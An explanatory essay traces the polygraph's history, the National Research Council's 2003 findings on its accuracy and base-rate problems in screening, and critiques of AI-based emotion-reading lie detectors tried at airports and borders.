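# The polygraph's history as a caution for detecting deception in AI systems

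## What is the polygraph, and how did it spread in 1920s and 1930s America?

The polygraph records a person's breathing, blood pressure, pulse and sweating while they answer questions. An examiner then infers from the record whether the answers were deceptive. American police forces and businesses adopted the polygraph in the 1920s and 1930s, before anyone had shown that it could reliably tell lies from truth, and police and government agencies in the United States still use it. Writers on newer technology cite this history as a warning. The Week's *The false promise of the lie detector*, for instance, treats it as the clearest warning available about AI lie detectors. The history also bears on newer work on tools to catch AI models that deceive their users.

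### How an examination runs

A polygraph records bodily signals that examiners use to judge whether someone is lying. A rubber tube across the chest stretches with each breath, an inflated cuff on the upper arm picks up pulse and blood pressure, and electrodes on two fingers pass a tiny current through the hand. The current flows more easily as the skin sweats. On older machines, each signal moved a pen across a strip of paper, producing the polygraph chart. Examiners claim to detect lying only indirectly. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, they claim that fear of detection or some other arousal makes the body react more strongly during a lie than at other times. The committee judged the scientific basis for that claim weak.

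Recording is the middle part of the procedure. It follows a pretest interview, in which the examiner explains the test, goes over the questions to make sure both people understand them the same way, and often tries to convince the examinee that the machine will catch any lie. Some examiners add a demonstration. Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector* describes a card trick used by Leonarde Keeler, the polygraph's leading promoter in the 1930s. The subject picked a playing card and answered no to every question about it, and the operator then named the card, using a marked deck to be sure of getting it right.

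With the sensors attached, the examiner asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If a question about the matter under investigation draws a strong reaction, the examiner usually returns to it, asks the examinee to explain the reaction, and may repeat the questions. An examination is therefore partly an interrogation, and the National Research Council warned that describing it as a purely physiological measurement is misleading. The examiner's manner or prior opinion of the suspect can change the readings.

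Examiners read the chart by comparing the examinee's reactions to different questions. In one numerical system, described in 2016 teaching notes from the University of Arizona, the examiner pairs each question about the offence with a comparison question and gives the pair up to three points for each bodily signal. The points are negative if the offence question produced the larger reaction and positive if it produced the smaller one. A total below −6 counts as deceptive, a total above +6 as truthful, and anything in between as inconclusive. According to the notes, examiners typically work less strictly than this and combine the chart with the facts of the case, the examinee's behaviour and their own hunches.

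Polygraph examiners have mainly used two question formats. The older is the relevant-irrelevant test, in which the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you rob the bank on Friday?") and about neutral matters ("Is today Monday?"). The examiner treats a stronger reaction to the questions about the crime as a sign of lying. But an innocent suspect may also find a question about a bank robbery more upsetting than one about the day of the week.

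The comparison question test, which grew out of work by the lawyer John Reid around the middle of the twentieth century, is meant to distinguish a guilty person's reaction from an innocent person's worry about being accused. In a robbery case, the examiner asks about the robbery and compares the reaction with the response to a question meant to worry an honest person, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Most people have something to hide there, or at least feel unsure of their answer. The examiner assumes that an innocent person will worry more about this broad question and that the robber will worry more about the robbery. The test therefore depends on finding a question that troubles an innocent person more than the accusation does.

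Both formats can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a truthful person whom the test marks as deceptive. Floyd Fay, an Ohio man facing a murder charge in 1978, agreed to a polygraph test because he knew he was innocent. He failed it, a court convicted him, and he spent more than two years in prison before investigators found the real killers. A false negative is a liar who passes. A well-publicised case occurred in San Francisco as early as 1922.

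### From a Harvard laboratory to the Berkeley police

The polygraph's invention has no agreed date because so many people contributed to it. Geoffrey Bunn's social history of the lie detector, *The Truth Machine* (2012), begins its discussion of the question in 1907 with the psychiatrist Carl Jung and the Harvard psychologist Hugo Münsterberg, each of whom has been credited with the invention. Münsterberg's student William Moulton Marston turned the idea into a usable test. Marston put an ordinary blood pressure cuff on the subject's arm, took readings about five times a minute during questioning, and drew a curve through them. He published his findings in 1917 and called the method "practically infallible".

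The first sceptical review came in the same year. Marston had offered his test to the government as a way of finding spies, and a wartime committee of the National Research Council asked a group under John Shepard to assess it. Shepard doubted that blood pressure was a good measure. He wrote that other bodily reactions might be more sensitive, but that so many circumstances could produce them that it would be practically impossible to decide an individual case. The Council printed this history as an appendix to its 2003 review and remarked that modern critics would recognise many of the problems. Marston later reported 97 correct judgments in 100 criminal cases in Boston, but the only source for that figure is his own 1938 book.

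August Vollmer, the police chief in Berkeley, California, wanted to replace the "third degree" with scientific methods. American police at the time got many of their confessions this way, by beating or otherwise tormenting suspects. Vollmer gave the job to John Larson, a rookie officer with a doctorate in physiology. Larson's 1921 machine improved on Marston's cuff by recording continuously and by tracing breathing alongside blood pressure. According to the historian Ken Alder's *The Lie Detectors* (2007), Larson was the first to take such recordings while subjects answered alternating relevant and irrelevant questions.

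Larson's first real case was a run of thefts at College Hall, a boarding house for ninety women students at the University of California. Someone was taking silk underwear, letters, cash and jewellery, including a diamond ring worth $400. Alder opens his book with the officer who had the case before Larson and had little evidence except gossip. One suspect had a "big innocent baby stare". Another, Helen Graham, was older than her housemates, had trained as a nurse, and wore jewellery that seemed too good for her modest Kansas background. The officer noted that she was "of the highly nervous type".

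Larson tested the residents in turn, and Graham's blood pressure, pulse and breathing changed suddenly. The police questioned her repeatedly until she confessed. She then left the university and went home. Newspapers reported a triumph. PBS's documentary *The Lie Detector* (2023), whose speakers include Alder and Bunn, recounts that the thefts at College Hall then started again. Graham wrote to Larson to explain her confession. She had been hiding a history of sexual abuse, and she had made admissions to stop the questioning before the machine could reveal it. Alder says in the film that Larson could never be sure Graham was the thief.

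The case does not clearly support either side. Larson's chart picked out someone with a secret, but the secret may have had nothing to do with the ring. The case lacked ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether the person had lied, because the only confirmation was a confession that the test had helped to produce.

In 1922, Henry Wilkens of San Francisco told police that a robber had shot his wife on the road home from a day trip. He passed Larson's test, and the police dropped the investigation. A month later, a man already in jail admitted that Wilkens had paid for the killing. A Washington Monthly review of Alder's book reports that the San Francisco police swore never to use the device again. The case also added to Larson's own growing doubts about the test, according to New Humanist's *Lie detector tests are bogus*.

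In 1923 an appeals court rejected lie-detection evidence in the case of James Frye, who had confessed to murdering a Washington doctor and then withdrawn the confession. Marston had tested Frye in jail and found him truthful, but the trial judge refused to let the jury hear about the test, and the jury convicted him. The appeals court upheld the refusal. It held that a scientific technique must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that Marston's blood-pressure test had not gained it among physiologists and psychologists. Frye spent eighteen years in prison. The ruling concerned Marston's cuff and not Larson's machine, but most American courts relied on it to exclude polygraph results of every kind, though a few state and local courts admitted them. Its standard remained the main rule for scientific testimony for seventy years.

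### Keeler takes it to market

The lie detector might have faded away after *Frye* without Keeler. Few police departments had shown interest in it during the 1920s, despite the newspaper coverage, and Mayor Jimmy Walker of New York said the old-fashioned nightstick worked better. Keeler had come to the machine as a high-school student and amateur magician, when Vollmer set him to work with Larson. He built a standard, portable version in 1926 and later added electrodes that register sweating. He patented his design in 1931. By then he was working in Chicago, at a crime laboratory that local businessmen had paid for after the St Valentine's Day massacre of 1929, in which gunmen killed seven members of a gang.

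The timing helped Keeler, because police needed another way to get suspects to talk. In 1931 a federal commission published the Wickersham Report, which documented police brutality across the country, and the Supreme Court later threw out confessions that officers had obtained by violence. Police could still use the polygraph to get confessions after *Frye*, because a confession was admissible even if the chart that had prompted it was not. Officers travelled to Chicago to learn the technique from Keeler and took it home. He openly attributed the device's success "in large measure to the psychological effect it has in bringing about confessions".

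Alder found surveys from the 1930s of how often people confessed when examiners accused them of lying. About 60 per cent confessed to Keeler and the examiners he had trained, compared with 6 per cent in the Indiana State Police, where the examiner had trained under Larson, who forbade his students to bluff. The comparison is with a single police force, so it cannot rule out other differences, and nobody knows how many of the confessions were true. But the examiners used much the same kind of instrument, so it is hard to attribute the tenfold gap to the instrument.

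Employers became better customers than the police. Banks first hired Keeler to solve particular thefts, and he found that many employees besides the culprit had pocketed small sums. He offered to return and test the whole staff every six months, promising that those who had taken money would become the bank's most honest employees. In his first two years in Chicago he tested more than a thousand bank tellers and shop clerks, and the fees became his main income. Unlike Larson's testing at College Hall, this was screening, the testing of many people when no particular offence is known. A bank could see that people confessed or that losses fell, but it had no easy way to check whether the verdicts were right.

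Larson watched all this with growing disgust. Soon after College Hall he had written that no existing test was suitable "for the positive identification of deception". He published in scientific journals, while Keeler controlled who could buy his machines and did not systematically submit his methods to outside review. By 1951 Larson estimated that examiners misread as many as 40 per cent of charts. He said that in many places the lie detector was "nothing more than a psychological third degree", the practice he and Vollmer had meant to end. Shortly before his death in 1965 he called the invention "a Frankenstein's monster, which I have spent over 40 years in combatting", though he still hoped to use the recordings in psychiatric treatment.

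### Why the United States?

The components of a polygraph were ordinary medical equipment, available in any developed country. Yet Keeler sold only one machine abroad in his lifetime. Alder gives several explanations for this.

Ken Alder told Daniel Hautzinger in *Why America Is the Only Country That Embraced the Lie Detector* that the immediate cause was police reform. American police forces answered to city governments, without the national standards and discipline of their British or French counterparts, and many were corrupt. Reformers wanted something that would restrain officers as well as expose suspects. Alder also sees a wider American habit of distrusting personal discretion and handing contentious judgments to measurements that look objective. He compares the lie detector to the IQ test, which dates from the same period. Somebody still has to frame the questions for both, and the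 lie detector's operator, not the machine, decides that a person has lied.

The polygraph also spread because publicity and confessions reinforced each other. Alder compares the device to a placebo because it frightens liars only if they believe in it. Keeler therefore needed newspapers, films and comic strips to spread its reputation, and each confession gave them another story. Marston added to the publicity with advertisements for razor blades and later with Wonder Woman, the comic-book heroine whose lasso makes people tell the truth. If Alder is right, the lack of proof that the polygraph could detect lies did little to slow its spread, because buyers were paying for confessions and got them.

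Reviewers admired Alder's *The Lie Detectors* but had reservations. William Grimes (2007), in *The Tangled Web of the Truth Machine*, found its account of the invention and early years "often confusing on the specifics". The psychologist Maura Pilotti regretted in her review that Alder doesn't carefully describe the different machines, so the apparatus itself remains elusive. Tal Golan (2014), in a review of Bunn's *The Truth Machine*, observed that Alder approaches the large social questions through the lives of his characters, while Bunn addresses them directly. Bunn emphasizes an earlier change in thinking. Nineteenth-century criminologists had looked for a criminal type, and a machine for testing anybody made sense only once people thought that anybody might be guilty. He argues that crime novelists were the first to think so. Golan thought that Bunn's account, too, left it unclear why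 a science from Europe was received most warmly in America.

Alder's claim that "only the United States" makes significant use of the polygraph is also too broad. The National Research Council names Israel, Japan and Canada as countries where polygraph testing is widely used, so the claim fits Keeler's lifetime better than later decades. Police reform is a convincing explanation for the polygraph's use in Berkeley in 1921, but it cannot explain its use by banks, which had no third degree to replace. The confessions and the deterrent effect seem enough to explain why banks used it.

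After the Second World War, the federal government became the polygraph's largest new customer. In 1946 Keeler began testing workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government processed uranium for atomic bombs. The National Research Council says he tested 690 employees of one contractor, while Alder elsewhere says all 18,000 residents were tested. The programme ended in 1953 amid accusations of coercion, but by then the CIA and the Army were running their own tests, and the State Department was using the polygraph in its purge of homosexual employees. Private businesses then adopted the test on a far larger scale. By the 1980s, Alder writes, between 5,000 and 10,000 operators were testing two million Americans a year. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 barred most private employers from requiring applicants or staff to take the test, and PBS says this cut polygraph use by 90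 per cent. The law exempts security firms, some other businesses, and federal, state and local government.

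## What did the National Research Council find in 2003?

The 1988 law left the federal government free to test its own staff, and in 1999 the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began a new polygraph programme. The department had recently investigated Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at its Los Alamos laboratory, for espionage that nobody ever proved, and officials had disagreed about how to read his 1998 polygraph test. The new programme covered about 1,300 employees in sensitive positions, and a year later Congress extended it to several thousand more. According to Fienberg and Stern's *In Search of the Magic Lasso* (2005), the department then asked the National Research Council, at the request of Congress, to study how well the polygraph separates lies from truth, even when examinees try to beat it. Stephen Fienberg, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University,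 chaired the council's committee for the study. The council released its findings in October 2002, and the printed book is dated 2003.

The committee distinguished accuracy from construct validity. Accuracy is how closely the test's verdicts match what people did. Construct validity is evidence, based on a tested theory, that the polygraph measures deception and not something that often accompanies it. Researchers can check accuracy only on people they can test, and they can't realistically recruit a sample of working spies. A sound theory would give some reason to expect that a test that works on students will also work on spies.

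### How accurate was the test?

Polygraph studies often report the percentage of correct verdicts. The National Research Council rejected this measure because it is too easy to inflate. An examiner can raise it by calling difficult charts inconclusive and leaving them out of the count. In nine Defense Department datasets, the share of inconclusive charts ranged from none to half. The percentage also depends on what share of examinees are lying and on the threshold, the score beyond which a chart counts as deceptive.

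The committee instead used AUROC, which it called the "accuracy index". Suppose each chart gets a score, which is higher when the signs of deception are stronger, and the examiner flags everyone who scores above some threshold. Liars tend to score higher than truthful people, but the two groups overlap, so lowering the threshold catches more liars and also flags more truthful people. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of liars caught (the sensitivity) against the share of truthful people flagged (the false positive rate) at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar scores higher than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

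Even with an AUROC of 0.8, the examiner must choose a threshold for calling someone deceptive. At one threshold, the test catches 50 per cent of liars and flags 12 per cent of truthful people. At another, it catches 88 per cent of liars and flags half of truthful people. The committee described setting the threshold as a policy choice and found that government polygraph programmes showed little awareness of making it.

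The National Research Council based its estimate of accuracy on 57 studies that met its minimum standards. Fifty were laboratory studies, with 52 datasets covering 3,099 examinations. Typically, some volunteers, often students or military trainees, committed a mock crime and lied about it, while others committed no crime and told the truth. The median AUROC across these datasets was 0.86, and the middle half lay between 0.81 and 0.91. The other seven studies used 582 tests from the files of police forces and polygraph examiners, and their median was 0.89.

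On this evidence the committee accepted that the polygraph can help to identify liars. When the test concerned a specific incident and the examinees had no training in beating it, examiners could tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". But at thresholds that flagged roughly 10 per cent of truthful people, the share of liars caught varied from 43 per cent in one study to 100 per cent in another. Half the laboratory datasets had 48 subjects or fewer, so chance explains some of this spread, but probably not all, and the committee had little success finding other causes. Later studies did no better than earlier ones and, if anything, did worse.

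The committee thought even these figures were too high for real use. Laboratory examiners were usually more skilled than those in the field, and they tested people during or soon after the mock crime, under unusually clear-cut conditions. Similarly, medical tests seldom perform as well in ordinary clinics as in their first trials.

The field studies lacked independent ground truth, the same problem Larson had at College Hall. Researchers often relied on confessions to establish who had lied. If a guilty suspect failed the test and confessed when the examiner pressed him, his case could enter a study as a correct verdict. If he passed, the questioning might stop without a confession, and the researchers might never learn of the mistake. Examiners also usually knew something about the evidence before they began, so a correct verdict might depend as much on the case file as on the chart.

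Polygraph examiners argue that laboratory studies understate accuracy because volunteers have little to lose. They say a real criminal has more to fear and so reacts more strongly when lying. But an innocent suspect also has more to fear in a real case, and that fear could look the same on the chart. Only one of the laboratory experiments gave its subjects something serious to lose, and it was too small to settle the question.

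### What counts as a correct answer in screening?

Almost all of this evidence concerned specific incidents, while the Energy Department wanted to screen its staff. Screening examiners must use broad questions, such as whether the employee has ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. Two employees who have made the same careless remark at home may react differently to that question because only one feels guilty about it. The committee found only one field study directly relevant to the accuracy of screening job applicants, and that study was flawed. The committee concluded that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigations of specific incidents.

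In early results from the Energy Department's own programme, 85 of the first 2,000 people tested reacted strongly enough to need further testing, and all 85 then admitted to some minor lapse, such as "pillow talk" about their work. Agency officials had repeatedly told the committee that they were looking for serious breaches. By that standard all 85 were false positives, unless some were hiding something worse, yet some of the programme's representatives took the admissions as proof of high accuracy. The committee had also often heard that almost everyone with a security clearance has broken some minor rule. Examiners might therefore have obtained just as many admissions by pressing 85 people who had passed, but the department had no such comparison.

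### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a fairly accurate test works poorly when almost everyone who takes it is innocent. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 employees, including ten spies. It assumed an AUROC of 0.90, which is higher than it expected the polygraph to achieve in practice, and compared a "suspicious" threshold with a "friendly" one. The last row of the table adds the result of passing everyone.

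| Policy | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious threshold | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 84% |
| Friendly threshold | 2 | 8 | 39 | 99.5% |
| Pass everybody | 0 | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |

At the suspicious threshold, eight of the ten spies (80 per cent) fail the test, along with 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees (about 16 per cent). Investigators would have to look into all 1,606 people to find the eight spies, or about 200 loyal employees for each spy.

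The agency can fail fewer loyal employees by requiring stronger signs of deception. With this friendly threshold, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. The test passes 9,951 loyal employees and catches two spies, so over 99.5 per cent of its verdicts are correct. Passing everybody without a test would be more accurate, at 99.9 per cent, because the agency would be wrong only about the ten spies.

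The same test looks much better in a police investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the suspicious threshold catches 4,000 of them and flags 800 innocent people, so five out of six who fail are guilty. The false positive rate is still 16 per cent. The result differs because the base rate, the share of deceptive people among those tested, is one in two here and one in a thousand among the employees. In the committee's calculations, the base rate mattered far more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test.

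Several federal agencies seemed to use friendly thresholds. As the National Research Council noted, the Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, about 3 per cent, had produced strong reactions or substantive information. The FBI tested about 700 staff after discovering that one of its agents, Robert Hanssen, was a spy, and fewer than 1 per cent had results it could not resolve. The committee judged that Hanssen, if tested three times during 15 years of spying, would probably have escaped detection until he had done considerable damage. The CIA had the opposite problem. At one point it had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years.

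### No reaction is unique to lying

A polygraph verdict is meaningful only if lying reliably causes arousal and arousal reliably changes the signals the instrument records. The National Research Council found this causal chain weak, mainly because other states of mind can produce the same bodily reactions as lying.

The comparison question test is meant to solve this problem by giving innocent people something else to worry about. The committee doubted that examiners could reliably choose comparison questions that worry innocent people more than the relevant questions do, and guilty people less. A loyal weapons scientist may react more strongly to "Have you committed espionage?" than to a question about whether she has ever taken something that wasn't hers. Truthful people may also react the way liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or others already think they are guilty.

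Polygraph researchers had offered several theories of why liars react more strongly. One was that a lie conflicts with a lifelong habit of answering truthfully. Another was that a question about a crime revives the emotions the criminal felt while committing it. But an innocent witness to a violent crime might also react strongly when asked to recall it, and a suspect who expects a false accusation may feel a conflict with the examiner. The theories used to justify the comparison question test thus predict that some truthful people will look deceptive. Nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail in a polygraph setting.

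The concealed information test has a somewhat firmer rationale. The examiner asks about details that only someone involved would know, such as whether a thief took $10, $20, $30, $40 or $50. An innocent person has a one-in-five chance of reacting most strongly to the right amount, and only about one chance in 3,000 of reacting most strongly to the right detail on all five of five such questions. The median AUROC was 0.88 for this format and 0.85 for the comparison question test, but the difference could have been due to chance. The examiner must also know the details of a specific event, so the format is no use in ordinary employee screening.

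The committee compared the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Scientists understand how different materials appear in an X-ray image, so security staff have some reason to trust the machine even with objects that nobody has tried to smuggle before. Polygraph examiners have no comparable theory. This lack is most serious for countermeasures, which are deliberate attempts to beat the test. People can consciously alter every signal the polygraph records, and in some laboratory conditions liars have passed by doing so. Spies have stronger motives and more resources to learn these methods than students do. The committee could not tell how often trained examiners would notice countermeasures. It also found no serious effort, in almost a century of research, to establish the polygraph's construct validity.

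### Would a fake machine work as well?

Many police and security officials valued the polygraph for the admissions it produced, as Keeler had in the 1930s. The committee accepted that people make admissions during polygraph examinations, but thought this might be because they believe the machine can detect lies, whether or not it can. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers attach people to an inert machine and tell them that it detects lies. Quigley-Fernandez and Tedeschi ran one in 1978 with students who had received advance information about how to answer a classroom test. Of the 20 students attached to the fake machine, 13 admitted having the information, compared with one of the 20 questioned without it.

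The experiment was small, and a student with an unfair advantage in a test has much less to lose than a murder suspect. Still, it shows that a machine that measures nothing can get people to tell the truth. The National Research Council knew of no evidence that people confess more readily to a real polygraph than to a fake one. It had no direct evidence from real interrogations either, so it could not say how many confessions resulted even partly from a correct reading of the chart.

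The committee called these benefits "utility" and kept them separate from validity. A sticker advertising a burglar alarm may deter burglars from a house that has no alarm, and the polygraph may similarly deter spies. Committee members heard that the handlers of John Walker, a retired naval officer who pleaded guilty in 1985 to spying for the Soviet Union, had told him to refuse promotion to any post that required a polygraph test. This is an anecdote, and direct research on deterrence was lacking, but the committee thought the polygraph probably had some deterrent value.

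This sort of utility depends on people believing in the test, and the officials who run it may come to believe in it too. The committee found that polygraph and counterintelligence officials widely believed that someone who passes is "cleared". But in the committee's own example, passing the test under the friendly threshold lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to about 8 in 10,000. The committee warned that such overconfidence could lead agencies to relax other precautions and spend money on the polygraph that would do more good elsewhere.

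The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It said that agencies that used it anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against the employee. Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but for very rare conditions they use either a far more accurate test or a better follow-up test for those who test positive. Polygraph examiners have no such follow-up test.

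The committee also called for a larger research programme on detecting and deterring security threats. It wanted a substantial part of the programme run by organisations whose job is not to detect deception and that are not committed to any particular technique. It expected entrepreneurs to bring agencies many new lie detection methods and to oversell many of them. Before relying on a method, an agency should ask how a truthful answer might produce a false positive. It should also look for studies in which the scorers did not know who lied, and for results from people whose data the developers did not use to build the scoring system.

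### Defenders of the polygraph

Some of the committee's findings support the polygraph. Examiners do much better than chance when they ask about a specific incident, and in 2003 no alternative had outperformed them. The committee also considered a suspect who, on other evidence, had a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. It calculated that if the suspect failed a test with an AUROC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars, the chance that they were deceptive would be 81 per cent. That could help detectives decide where to look next, though about one in five such suspects who failed would be innocent.

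Some proponents argue that the comparison question test is at least 90 per cent accurate, that the 2003 analysis supports this figure, and that courts should admit the results. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since the report. They concluded that proponents had misrepresented the report, that the quality of research had changed little, and that the committee's conclusions still stood. In their account, the test performs better than chance, but its error rate remains unknown.

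In the committee's model, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 gets about 82 per cent of verdicts right, not 90 per cent, when the threshold makes it equally accurate for liars and truthful people. Even a test that was 90 per cent accurate for both groups would be inadequate for screening. Among the 10,000 imaginary employees, it would catch nine of the ten spies but also flag 999 loyal staff.

### Federal agencies still use it

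The scientific criticism had little effect on government policy. In 2006 the Federation of American Scientists observed that polygraph screening was increasing. Three law-enforcement agencies, the FBI, the DEA and the ATF, had given about 28,000 pre-employment polygraph tests in fiscal years 2002 to 2005.

In 2026, after classified details about weapons stockpiles appeared in the press, investigators used the polygraph to look for leakers among some of the most senior people in the American military. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* (2026) reported that several dozen people took the test that summer, including combatant commanders, who lead American forces across whole regions. Officials told the network that senior staff often take routine polygraph tests, but that testing so many at once was extremely rare. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon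 Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, reported that about 50 of those tested were on the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, drew on 27 years at the CIA to call such tests "more theater than fact", and he distrusts the certainty they seem to offer.

Two of CBS News's sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaking. Suppose investigators test 50 people, one of whom is the leaker. With the suspicious threshold in the committee's example, about eight of the 49 innocent people would fail on average, so a group with no failures suggests a much friendlier threshold. But with the committee's friendly threshold, the leaker would have an 80 per cent chance of passing. Investigators could therefore easily see no failures even if the leaker was among the people they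 tested.

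## Does the warning apply to AI that reads people's faces, voices and bodies?

Two journalists have argued that AI lie detectors are repeating the polygraph's history. Amit Katwala, who wrote the 2019 article in The Week, thinks the polygraph stayed popular because people believed it worked, and that AI lie detectors exploit the same faith in anything that looks scientific. He also points to the people made to take such tests, from suspected dissidents and homosexuals in the 1960s to asylum seekers and migrants today. He overstates his case when he writes that the polygraph "did not work", since the National Research Council found that it does much better than chance when examiners ask about a specific incident. But the council's findings on screening support him, and most of the new tools are for screening.

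In MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020), Jake Bittle judged the psychology behind the new systems "even flimsier" than the research behind the polygraph. His main example of the danger is a case involving an ordinary polygraph. Police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of a knifepoint robbery in 2006, and he asked for a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died days before the test, and he failed it. An officer told the jury that the machine was a reliable "truth indicator", and Mervilus spent more than three years in prison before an appeals court threw out the conviction. A second jury acquitted him in 40 minutes. Bittle blames the first jury's belief in the machine more than the machine itself. He thinks AI's modern image is spreading that belief to settings where the polygraph was too slow or legally barred,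 such as border crossings and job interviews at private companies.

The polygraph's history suggests that people will trust these tools too much. It can't show whether the tools work, and the evidence on that differs between software that reads faces, software that tracks eyes, and new ways of recording the signals a polygraph measures.

### From facial movement to emotion to honesty

Emotion recognition software infers a person's feelings from their face, voice or body. Using it to catch liars takes three steps. First, a camera records how the face moves, such as the eyebrows drawing together. Next, the software infers an emotion from the movement, such as fear. Then the software or its operator infers from the fear that the person is lying or planning harm. Computers have become good at measuring movement, but both inferences can be wrong even when the measurement is perfect.

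The idea that faces reveal emotions in a standard way owes much to the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion*, Crawford (2021) recounts how Ekman took a set of flash cards to the Fore people of Papua New Guinea in 1967, looking for evidence that all humans show the same small set of emotions. Ekman later argued that people make tiny involuntary facial movements, called micro-expressions, that reveal feelings they are trying to hide. He advised several American security agencies.

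*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, compared the standard view with the published evidence. They reviewed more than 1,000 findings, according to the Waisman Center's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019). A scowl is a dependable sign of anger only if people scowl most of the time when they are angry and rarely when they aren't. The paper found that people do scowl when angry, and smile when happy, more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in many ways, and one expression can go with several emotions depending on the situation. The paper concluded that it is not possible to "confidently infer happiness from a smile", a line that TIME later quoted. The 2003 report had reached a similar conclusion about the bodily signals that the polygraph records.

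Other experiments support this. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports a machine-learning analysis of photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Two studies in northern Tanzania, reported in *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* (2020), found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in the same faces.

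Before the 2019 review appeared, the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner and a co-author had defended the older view in a reply to a newspaper article by Barrett. They complained that she was misleading the public about a broad field of research and should settle the dispute in scientific journals. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), a study of people in North America, Europe and Japan, provides the best recent evidence for their side. Using 45,231 videos of people's reactions, the researchers identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish what people felt. Software can therefore probably learn something about people's feelings from their faces, at least when they have no reason to hide them. But a border guard or an interviewer would use it on people who may have a reason to hide what they feel.

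Commercial developers also have a problem with ground truth. Crawford describes a start-up that collected the expressions of more than 10 million people from 87 countries and paid workers, mostly in Cairo, to label them. The workers could say what a face looked like to them, but they could not know what the person felt. Software trained on such labels could match the workers' answers almost every time and still be wrong about the emotion. Crawford co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University. Sophos News (2019) reported that she said the industry had "markedly shaky foundations" and that the institute had called for laws to regulate it. Ekman, who helped to develop early versions of the technology, now also favours heavy regulation, though his reason, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, is privacy.

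Even an AI system that read emotions perfectly could not tell from them alone whether someone was lying. A traveller may look afraid because she is smuggling drugs, because she fears flying, or because the last border guard she met was violent. Ewout Meijer, a psychologist at Maastricht University, told MIT Technology Review that AI might detect facial expressions better than people do without anyone knowing whether those expressions indicate deception. He said psychologists don't agree on which expressions go with lying, or even on whether any do.

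### Trials at airports and borders

The United States tried this reasoning at airports before software could do the work. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration launched Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), which trained officers to look for possible terrorists using 94 criteria, including micro-expressions. The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work* (2026) puts the cost at $900 million between 2007 and 2013. Critics objected that the programme led to racial profiling and that the agency had deployed it without scientific evidence that it could work. They had good reason to doubt it, since people asked to tell lies from truth are right only 54 per cent of the time on average, across the 206 studies that Katwala cites. SPOT is weak evidence of how well a computer would do, because its observers were human. But the government did spend heavily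 on inferring intent from faces before testing whether it could be done, much as Keeler's customers had bought the polygraph.

The Department of Homeland Security also tried to build an automated system to look for criminal tendencies in people's eye and body movements. Researchers told Bittle that officials could not agree whether to use Ekman's micro-expressions as a guide, and the department wound the project down in 2011.

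The European Union's trial did use AI. The EU funded iBorderCtrl, a research project with a budget of about €4.5 million that tested an automated lie detector on volunteers at borders in Greece, Hungary and Latvia. The technology came from Silent Talker, a system that researchers at Manchester Metropolitan University began developing in the early 2000s. Silent Talker tracks about 40 features of a person's face and posture, such as blinking and head angle, and looks for combinations of movements that match those of liars in its training videos. Jim O'Shea, one of its developers, told Bittle that "we don't have a functioning model, and we don't need one", because the AI works out the pattern itself.

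The developers ran the published tests of Silent Talker themselves. Janet Rothwell, who built the first version, said it never exceeded 80 per cent accuracy while she worked on it. It failed completely if the person wore glasses. Her interviews all concerned a staged theft and took place under the same lighting. The training group in a 2018 paper had 32 people, with twice as many men as women and no black or Hispanic participants. A company spokesperson said its experiments together covered hundreds of people, but that some of the results were confidential.

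Such a narrow sample is a problem because people's bodies don't react the same way everywhere. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the psychologist David Lykken reported that Bedouin tribesmen in the Negev desert reacted far less on the polygraph than Israeli Jews did. So a pattern that software learns from 32 volunteers in one laboratory may not hold for a Syrian family at the Greek border.

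The European Commission advertised iBorderCtrl as a "success story" in 2018. After activists and members of the European Parliament protested, a spokesperson described it as purely theoretical research.

American researchers had already tried a rival system on travellers flying into Bucharest in 2014. Their kiosk, AVATAR, questions people through an on-screen border agent and combines recordings of their voice, eyes and movements. The company selling it claimed it was 83 to 85 per cent accurate, but nobody had independently replicated that result by 2020. The company's representative expected better results at real borders because the stakes there are higher for liars, although they are also higher for honest travellers.

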